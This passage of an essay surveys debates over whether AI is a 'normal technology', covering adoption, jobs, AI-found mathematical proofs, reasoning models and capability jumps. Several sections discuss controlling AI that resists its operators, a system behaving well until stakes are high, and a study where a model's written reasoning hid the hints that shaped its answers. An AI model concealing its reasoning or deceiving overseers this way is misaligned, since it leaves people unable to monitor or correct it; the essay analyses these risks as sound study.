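Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on their own earlier research to support the premise that AI use spreads slowly. They examined about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting insurance risk or whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have good reasons to be cautious. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

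Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", in response to the objection that chatbots don't spread like factory motors because a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

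The last figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than it seems to. They say that the use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 had a switch that chose automatically between faster answers and longer reasoning, so hardly anyone had to learn anything. They treat this as a success for product design, which fits their stages, but it also means that one software update removed a barrier they had described as a matter of human habit.

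Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI adoption feels different from earlier transitions. In the 1990s, people waited for PC prices to fall, tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, and had already learned some of how to use it by the time they bought their own connection. New AI features reach users immediately, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. But Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

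The AI Futures Project objects that "AI as Normal Technology" focuses on the most cautious users, when the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A hospital needs committees, contracts and training sessions before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan can just type in a question.

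Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They add that many medical uses are mundane, such as transcribing notes, and that doctors remain liable for malpractice. The two surveys' results are too far apart for them to be measuring the same thing. But even the lower figure means chatbots had entered medicine without most of the institutional steps that once slowed such tools.

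Hours of use can also understate AI's importance. They are a reasonable measure for productivity, but a poor one for AI's influence on major decisions. After the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, people noticed that four popular chatbots, when asked to design a tariff policy, suggested much the same formula as the government's. The government denied using AI to set the tariffs. If an official had used it, one short session would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the hours Americans spent with AI.

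### Limits that better AI might remove

The third premise matters most if AI keeps improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could not rewrite a country's laws or reorganise its hospitals by improving its own design. This is why they said little in their original essay about recursive self-improvement, which their critics regard as the central question.

The AI Futures Project argues that some of these supposedly external limits come from weaknesses in today's AI. Self-driving software needed decades of road tests, yet a teenager can learn to drive in a few months on the same roads and under the same safety rules, because the teenager learns much more from each hour of practice. If future AI learned as efficiently, developers would need far fewer tests. The project also expects very capable AI to help with its own adoption, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

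A more modest form of this objection doesn't require AI to persuade anyone. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt to a job, whereas employers had to reorganise jobs around earlier machines. A law firm doesn't normally redesign the office before hiring a new assistant. If an AI agent could learn the firm's habits as an assistant does, the firm could postpone the redesign.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI seldom speeds up the slowest part of a process, because earlier technologies have already made the easy gains. They also expect competition to cancel some of the benefits. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, for example, the judge has more to read and the case may take longer.

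Both sides are right about some limits. Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to approve large claims, but the law requires an employee's signature and the insurer wants a two-year trial. Better AI would not change the signature rule, but it could make the trial much shorter, because the insurer wants two years mainly to find the agent's mistakes. The premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, though the remaining limits could still cause long delays.

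Narayanan told Cotra that the theory would be in trouble if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks. He also said he would significantly change his assessment if, by 2026, a general-purpose assistant could send emails and book flights out of the box, well enough that people wanted to use it. Office agents such as Claude Cowork have brought that test much closer to being met than it was in April 2025.

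### Work without a human bottleneck

Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to survive even if AI can eventually do every task that people do today. More and more jobs would consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. In his slides, Narayanan uses radiology to warn against judging a job's future by counting the tasks AI can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, though nobody has identified an ability that will keep radiologists ahead of AI.

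theahura, who expects AI that outdoes people at everything to leave them no work, tries to close off this escape with a proof by induction. If AI creates new jobs, such as supervising AI, it takes those as well, and the same reasoning applies to any jobs that follow. theahura allows for some demand for things made by people but expects it to be tiny, like the trade in hand-carved souvenirs.

People could still keep some work while computing power was scarce, but theahura's argument weakens the idea that supervision will always need people, because supervising is work like any other. Chess is a precedent. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams pairing a person with a computer, which for years could beat the best computers playing alone. By about 2013, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless.

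Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a special case because a computer's speed gives it an enormous advantage. They think most real problems involve so much chance that trained people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

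The forecasting prediction looks shaky. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027 if the trend continued. The prediction could still hold if models match those forecasters but don't surpass them. The evidence on persuasion is weaker. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the people it debated, but people can change their opinion in a debate without giving anything up.

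If human supervisors no longer added anything, companies would keep them only because laws or customers demanded it. Human control would then depend on the choice that *Lab vs. Life* identified, with market forces pushing against it.

### Attackers and uncontrolled systems

Slow diffusion offers little protection against criminals such as bioterrorists, who don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Cotra distinguished the moment when AI has replaced every job, which depends on the most conservative users, from the moment when it first does serious harm, which may need only one malicious user.

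Many people accept the thesis for jobs but not for safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that average economic growth and unemployment below 5% fitted the thesis well. But he feared that AI could develop dangerous abilities its makers had not foreseen, and thought this risk justified extraordinary government restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to him in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They agreed that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption, but explained that their case for safety never depended on slow adoption. It depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. So the conclusion that people will stay in control does not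 follow from the three premises about diffusion without the further premise that defences can keep up.

In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why they prefer resilience to keeping dangerous models out of circulation. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they think rival states can match the leading models within months. Defences spread across society would still work after a dangerous model had leaked.

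When Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a trial in which AI successfully guided high school students through making smallpox, he said he would rather tighten the screening of orders for biological materials than pause AI development. But he could see a case for some kind of pause as an exception if the evidence was compelling and attackers could not simply turn to an equally good open model.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI, even a system that resists its operators, without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. Operators can audit a system, monitor it, restrict its access and use simpler AI to watch it. This doesn't seem particularly hard to them, and they think companies will want to do it because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

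The AI Futures Project thinks that such measures are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but that they would fail against something much more capable. A good password stops an ordinary thief but not a determined national intelligence agency. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that companies racing each other have reasons to tolerate mistakes. Markets punish errors that customers notice, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on everyday failures, but they are much less likely to punish a system that behaves well until the stakes are high.

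Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe a speculative risk, because the true risk might be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements ruled it out, and contrast it with nuclear war, whose risk is real but unpredictable. The AI Futures Project doubts this distinction, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. It also recalls that some people dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. A risk that might be zero is worth studying, but that uncertainty doesn't justify acting as though it is zero.

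### The July 2026 restatement

Narayanan restated the thesis in his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. According to his account in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor, the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

The keynote's thesis concedes more than the earlier versions did. The 2025 essay claimed that the argument would apply even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. The guide that September repeated that the framework covered self-improving AI, but its authors acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such AI arrived. The keynote put this exception in the main statement of the thesis. If better AI can never remove the external limits, the thesis should not need an exception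 for self-improvement, so Narayanan appears less certain of the third premise than he was.

He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and said he was not very worried about AI self-improvement. He expected jobs to change radically and urged his audience to build skills that complement AI. His position is still far from the view that AI will make human work unnecessary within a few years, and is compatible with the employment figures so far.

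The exception may be too narrow, however. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to speed up very steeply but without a discontinuity. For people who need time to adapt, the speed of change matters more than whether it is smooth. A quantity that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold in two years without any sudden jump.

People also disagree about how soon the exception might apply. According to Derek Thompson, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI reaching self-improvement by 2028 at 60%. If that happens, a theory about the coming decades could need replacing within two years. Such forecasts rest on evidence of AI's technical progress, which a theory of diffusion barely covers.

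### The choice to refuse AI

Most critics think the word "normal" makes AI sound too safe. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk on AI in education, the education technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects that it makes AI sound inevitable. She thinks the phrase repeats a familiar story in which technology always moves in one direction and people call that direction progress. In her view, this story has the same effect as predictions of doom or abundance, because they all imply that people have no choice.

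Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of American factories after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers present themselves as neutral servants of progress while pursuing the aims of companies and government agencies. Watters argues that calling a technology normal hides the power of these institutions and makes its use look like a fact to accept instead of a decision somebody made.

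Watters admits that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is unfair. They explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. They say that people often decide against using AI, sometimes for rational reasons, and in Seoul Narayanan warned researchers against simply accepting that AI would do much of their work. Watters's claim that AI does not work as advertised is also weak. Many products still disappoint, but agents can now write working programs.

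Her criticism applies better to the policy advice. In his slides, Narayanan tells governments to promote diffusion, and the guide presents barriers to adoption mostly as obstacles to AI's benefits. Someone who starts from this advice will ask how a school can adopt AI well, but may never ask whether it should. A school might keep chatbots out of its classrooms because it is slow to learn, or because it has decided that its pupils need to write their own essays. Adoption statistics would count it as a non-user in either case.

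## Whether the ability to reason sets generative AI apart

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is mostly about how technologies spread. Another argument for a break starts from how generative AI works:

1. Earlier computing transitions made it cheaper to carry out steps that people had written down.
2. Current AI models can find the steps themselves.
3. They can do so in many fields, including ones their developers did not have in mind.
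4. So generative AI has a property that the earlier transitions lacked, and differs from them in kind.

People usually call this property reasoning, meaning the ability to get from known facts to a conclusion through steps that build on each other.

### Tasks that nobody could write down

The standard account of what older computers could do comes from "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003), by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules from a programmer. Some routine tasks are hard for people, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers. The economists listed legal writing, medical diagnosis and forming hypotheses as non-routine. They found that as computers spread, American industries used less labour for routine tasks and more for non-routine ones. They estimated that this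 change could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described the underlying difficulty in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but they can't explain how they do it well enough for a stranger to find the same friend. Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox. This was a problem for programmers because they had to supply every step of a task.

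State Farm ran into this problem in 1962. Ken Reeser could write rules for the simplest claims, but the rest went to a claims representative, who might sense that something was wrong with a driver's story without being able to list the signs. The PC, client-server, the web and SaaS let many more people use written rules but did little to help anyone write rules for that kind of judgement. The first premise leaves out much of what people valued about the web, the material other people had put there, but the computers that delivered it still followed programmers' instructions.

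### How a reasoning model is made

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model trained to predict text. This training already overcomes part of Polanyi's paradox, because books and letters contain many judgements by people who could not have stated the rules behind them. But the network does a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text it produces, so it often fails when it must answer a complicated question immediately.

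Writing out intermediate steps helps a model solve problems that require several steps. Suppose a repair costs $9,000, the customer pays the first $500 and the insurer covers 80% of the rest. A model can first write that $8,500 remains, then calculate the insurer's share as $6,800. Each result it writes becomes part of the input for the next step. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google included a few worked examples in their requests to a large model. Its score on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 18% to 57% without any further training.

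Developers then train the model to write more useful steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), when it released its R1 model in January 2025. The model attempts a problem with a known answer several times, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the better attempts and less likely to produce the text of the worse ones.

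Nobody has to tell the model which steps to take. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without showing it human solutions at this stage, and its accuracy on a competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became longer, and it began to check its work. Its original training text contained many examples of people doing this, so the model did not invent checking from nothing.

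Users can also improve results by using more computing power on a question. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success 99.4% of the time. This is very useful if a program can identify the right answer, but otherwise the user has no reliable way to choose among the 100.

### A claim handled without rules

Suppose a homeowner reports a flooded basement, and the insurer asks an agent to work out what the company owes but gives no procedure to follow. The agent reads the policy and finds that it covers burst pipes but not rising groundwater. The homeowner hasn't said which caused the flood, so the agent asks for the plumber's invoice and looks up the local rainfall. The invoice is dated two days before the reported flood, so the agent asks about that too.

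No programmer wrote a rule about comparing those dates. In 1962, this claim would have gone straight to a claims representative. People still wrote the policy and chose the goal, and they may have told the agent to get approval for payments above $5,000, but they didn't have to foresee every case.

The insurer will have more trouble checking the result than DeepSeek had checking competition answers, because experienced claims representatives may disagree about a fair settlement. The best evidence that models can find steps for themselves therefore comes from mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

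### The unit distance problem

An open problem in mathematics has no published solution to copy, and a proof fails if any necessary step is wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about a problem he posed in 1946. The company said this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

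The problem is to arrange *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance on the grid and then shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight grid points at a distance of √65 from any point far from the edge. Each such point therefore has 16 others at that distance, so the shrunken grid has about 8*n* pairs.

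With larger grids and better choices of distance, the number of pairs rises to *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it a fixed amount above 1, but the model found some that do. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that the exponent can be 1.014.

The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Number theorists had already proved that suitable systems exist, but hardly anyone had expected such systems to help with this problem.

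### What the model and the mathematicians did

OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and ran the model on them. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation.

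The nine outside mathematicians who wrote that paper checked the proof, shortened it and made it more general. For instance, Sawin noticed that the construction needed only one ordinary prime number, where the model had used several. People chose the problem and improved the solution, but the model produced the central idea and the first complete proof.

The nine disagree somewhat about how impressive this was. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts could have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Thomas Bloom explains that nobody had found it because doing so would have taken a good mathematician who spent a long time on the problem, tried to disprove what Erdős believed, thought it worth generalising his construction and knew the relevant number theory. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and made no progress.

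Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He suspects that this proof needs only a few, the first being to look for a counterexample. Even so, he doubts that anyone could now show that people can do some kind of mathematics that AI cannot do at all. He expects that any advantage people still have will be in efficiency.

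The result doesn't seem to have been a fluke. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the model arrived at the same central approach and produced a 22-page draft.

### From the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, any such map that is reversible near every point must be reversible as a whole. In July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

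Anyone can check the counterexample by hand. The map is reversible near every point, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so it isn't reversible as a whole. Finding the counterexample was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao explains that nearly 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, while the map has far fewer that can be adjusted. He concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find it. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

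OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In "The Mathocalypse" (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes one of that month's proofs, which established the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that for many problems, such as scheduling or dividing up a network, almost certainly no fast method can guarantee even slightly better approximate answers than the standard methods do. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

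The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow a predicted pattern. Anthropic had earlier asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. The attempt failed but raised the share of cases (zeros of the zeta function) proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

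*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. They confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, ran without errors and proved that exact statement. Several independent programs, written in different languages, then confirmed the proof was valid.

Alpöge contributed more to this proof than anyone did to the unit distance disproof before the model finished. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he had Claude work with him on combining ideas from a much simpler setting, and that he found the right place to apply them. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses the months of expert guidance and doubts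 that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge's involvement is a good reason to rely more on the unit distance result as evidence of a model finding its own steps, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous.

It can also be hard for outsiders to establish who or what deserves credit for a result. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. There were rumours about where the proof had come from, but OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

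### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should contain ideas that people can grasp and share. By that standard, 17 million lines of code do not yet count as a proof. McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes*: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

This is a serious complaint about what mathematicians want from their work, but it has little to do with whether a model can find the steps of a proof. If anything, the Riemann proof is Polanyi's paradox in reverse, because every step is written down but nobody yet understands how the steps work together. Human experts have already made sense of another AI proof, an October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*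 (2026).

### Earlier machines that learned

The second premise describes something older than generative AI. Arthur Samuel's draughts program improved through play in the 1950s, and insurers' fraud models calculated their own weights from past claims. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators at first took one of its moves, the 37th of the second game, for a mistake, but the move helped it win. Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the Riemann proof may be a similar moment for mathematics.

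In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) treats generative AI as a further development of machine learning, which had replaced hand-written rules. If the important change was from written rules to learned ones, it came decades before ChatGPT.

But people had to define the task for each of these earlier systems. AlphaGo could only play Go, and a fraud model can only score claims. A user can describe a new task to a reasoning model in a sentence, and the same model can help with a flooded basement or a geometry problem. The argument for a difference in kind therefore depends on breadth as well as learning.

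Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, give a different reason for seeing a break. They argue that writing stored people's thoughts and print copied them, but AI can analyse information and produce new ideas. This difference in function is real, but their mathematical version of the argument is less convincing. They define a revolution as the point at which AI multiplies the productivity of human thinking by more than some threshold, but never specify it. If the threshold were low enough, a slightly better spreadsheet would qualify. Their formula also measures a difference in degree, although they want to show that AI is different in kind.

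### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple researchers published the best-known case against machine reasoning, "The Illusion of Thinking", in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both failed completely on the hardest ones. As the puzzles became almost too hard for them to solve, the reasoning models wrote fewer reasoning steps, though they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure did not help much.

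Alex Lawsen replied in "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which listed an AI model as co-author. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767, and models could run out of space listing them. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models did well. He also found that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve some versions of a river-crossing puzzle that had no solution.

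These flaws were real, but they explained only some of the models' failures. When Spanish researchers repeated the tests without the impossible river puzzles, models solved very large ones but still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs. That puzzle takes only 255 moves, so lack of space was not the whole problem.

Even a model that got each move right 99.99% of the time would complete the 15-disc puzzle only about 4% of the time, because the solution takes so many moves. A person working without notes would probably do worse. But the State Farm computer of 1962 could have followed the procedure easily, so the models were failing at a kind of routine task that older computers did well. Their failure is evidence that they are unreliable, but it hardly suggests that they work like older software. Given the results of 2026, it also doesn't show that they are unable to reason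 about anything new.

The steps a model writes may also not be the ones that produced its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. An insurer's AI agent could likewise reject a claim for one reason and give another in its explanation. A checked proof doesn't have this problem, because its validity depends only on its steps, not on how the model found them.

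### Confident mistakes

Models that can solve famous problems still make simple mistakes and present them as fact. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude about the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture a couple of days after its discovery. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and the conjecture remained open. Claude's training had presumably ended before the discovery, but it corrected Cook instead of saying that its information might be out of date.

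Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a false answer, instead of declining, when it can't answer a factual question correctly. A model that fails on 400 of 1,000 questions and gives false answers to 236 of those 400 has a rate of 59%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had that rate in November 2026. In late October, the rates were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

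A 59% rate would be alarming in an employee who handled claims, but such large differences among language models suggest that the rate depends heavily on training and that guessing is not an unavoidable result of how the models work. The test measures knowledge of facts and willingness to admit ignorance, which are different from reasoning, since a person can argue well from a date they have misremembered.

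Wood similarly says in Alon and colleagues that the public sees AI's successful mathematical proofs but not the wrong ones. She also expects that it will often be easier for AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to find one. Proof-checking programs such as Lean largely solve this problem in mathematics, if someone has first checked that the theorem is stated correctly, but most office work has no equivalent.

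The premise about many fields is therefore the weakest. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Developers can train models on millions of automatically checked answers in mathematics and programming, but not in wedding planning. Still, agents already do ordinary office work, though unreliably, and the unit distance model was not built for mathematics. There is good evidence that models can reason in more than one field, but much less that they reason equally well in all of them.

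### Libraries, print and markets

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans reject the comparison between AI models and minds. In "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (2025), they group the models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have produced. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot about a flooded basement is consulting what a vast number of people have already written, through a new kind of index.

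Gopnik has also compared language models with children. In one experiment, she and her colleagues asked both to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with drawing, but a teapot has a round base to trace. Young children chose the teapot more often than the language models of 2023 did. The researchers concluded that the models were good at passing on what people already knew and worse at finding new uses for things.

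The unit distance disproof fits this view better than it may seem to, because the model drew on a large published literature. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, asks whether the researchers who wrote it expected an AI company to get headlines from it. Wood complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas, an omission that would also get a well-read colleague in trouble.

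But a library does not produce new theorems from the books it holds, and until July 2026 no book contained the map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture. The view also fits text prediction better than reinforcement learning, because a reasoning model learns partly from whether its own attempts succeed, and nobody has written many of those attempts before.

Farrell and his colleagues could answer that a market also produces something new. The price of wheat sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them could have worked out that price alone. This is a good answer, and it means that new results don't refute their view and that a cultural technology can differ in kind from the PC or SaaS. A market produces only prices, while people can ask a reasoning model for a proof, a program or a decision on a claim.

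### Reasoning, agency and consciousness

Reasoning, agency and consciousness are separate properties, though critics and enthusiasts often treat reasoning as evidence of a mind that wants things and has feelings. Agency here means the ability to pursue a goal by taking actions and responding to their results. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red.

A system can act, reason or be conscious without doing the other two. State Farm's Run 6A acted by paying claims, but it did no reasoning beyond its written rules. The unit distance model reasoned its way to a proof by producing text, without needing to send an email or open a file. A newborn baby is probably conscious but can't prove anything.

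The four-step argument needs only reasoning. Handling the flooded basement also takes some agency, because the agent has to request documents and decide what to do with them. Ordinary software supplies that agency by carrying out the model's commands. Neither case requires consciousness. Klenk points out that planning and using tools do not show that a system has mental states like ours. He thinks such abilities, along with fluent conversation, make it natural for people to treat a chatbot as though it had intentions, even if they don't believe it does.

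This also answers the common objection that a model cannot reason because it doesn't really understand anything. If understanding means consciously grasping an idea, the model may lack it, but the Jacobian counterexample is still correct. If it means being able to use an idea correctly in a new setting, the mathematical results are evidence that models sometimes can.

### A superficial difference in kind

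The ability to find steps looks like what Adler calls a superficial difference in kind, produced by differences in degree, rather than a radical one. Developers turned text predictors into reasoning models through larger networks, more training and longer written answers. Reinforcement learning was an important addition, but Samuel's draughts program had already learned from the results of its own play.

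A 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University also suggests continuity. They gave language models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. In these tests, reinforcement learning had mainly made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find. Later models have had far more of this training, so the finding may not apply to those that produced the 2026 proofs.

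Unlike the PC, the web and SaaS, generative AI gives users a machine that can work out its own procedure for a task described in ordinary language. This makes it different in kind from those earlier transitions and affects which work people can hand to a computer. The argument doesn't require an ingredient that earlier computing lacked entirely, and nobody has identified one.

It is still uncertain how much work that covers outside mathematics and programming. An insurer could test it by giving an AI agent several hundred old claims with the outcomes removed, then asking experienced staff to judge both its decisions and the original ones without knowing which were which.

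## Whether AI capabilities advance in jumps

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the earlier trend. A language model might gain an ability at a particular size, much as water turns to ice at a particular temperature. If AI improves in that way, today's models are a poor guide to what next year's will do.

Progress can be fast without jumps. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete has doubled every six months, from one hour to two and then to four. A model that manages eight hours six months later is on trend. A model that manages 64 hours at that point is 18 months ahead, because it represents two years of progress in six months. Progress can also accelerate without a jump if the doubling time shrinks from six months to three but no single model is far above the trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly distinguishes discontinuous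 progress from fast but continuous progress, which people arguing about AI often confuse.

### Faster machines and new functions

The economist William Nordhaus found in "Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing" (2007) that computer performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion over calculation by hand, or 41 to 46 doublings, depending on the standard used. The trend steepened sharply around the Second World War, and rapid improvement continued for decades as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and chips.

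Cheaper computing did not add new functions by itself. When State Farm moved its claims system onto the System/360, the newer machines ran the old programs, and programmers still had to write any new functions.

Generative AI can gain functions through more training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, without giving it a procedure for addition. According to the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, a version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions about half the time and three-digit additions less than 10% of the time. The full version, with 175 billion parameters, solved nearly all the two-digit additions and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

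The contrast is weaker now that developers train models by rewarding correct programs and proofs, but they still have to test a finished model to find out what else it can do.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, collects many cases like GPT-3's arithmetic. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Wei and colleagues took this idea from Anderson's "More Is Different". On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did far better.

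Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If a test gives credit for a five-digit answer only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time scores 8%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. When they counted wrong digits in GPT-3's sums instead, the improvement was gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave credit for nearly right answers.

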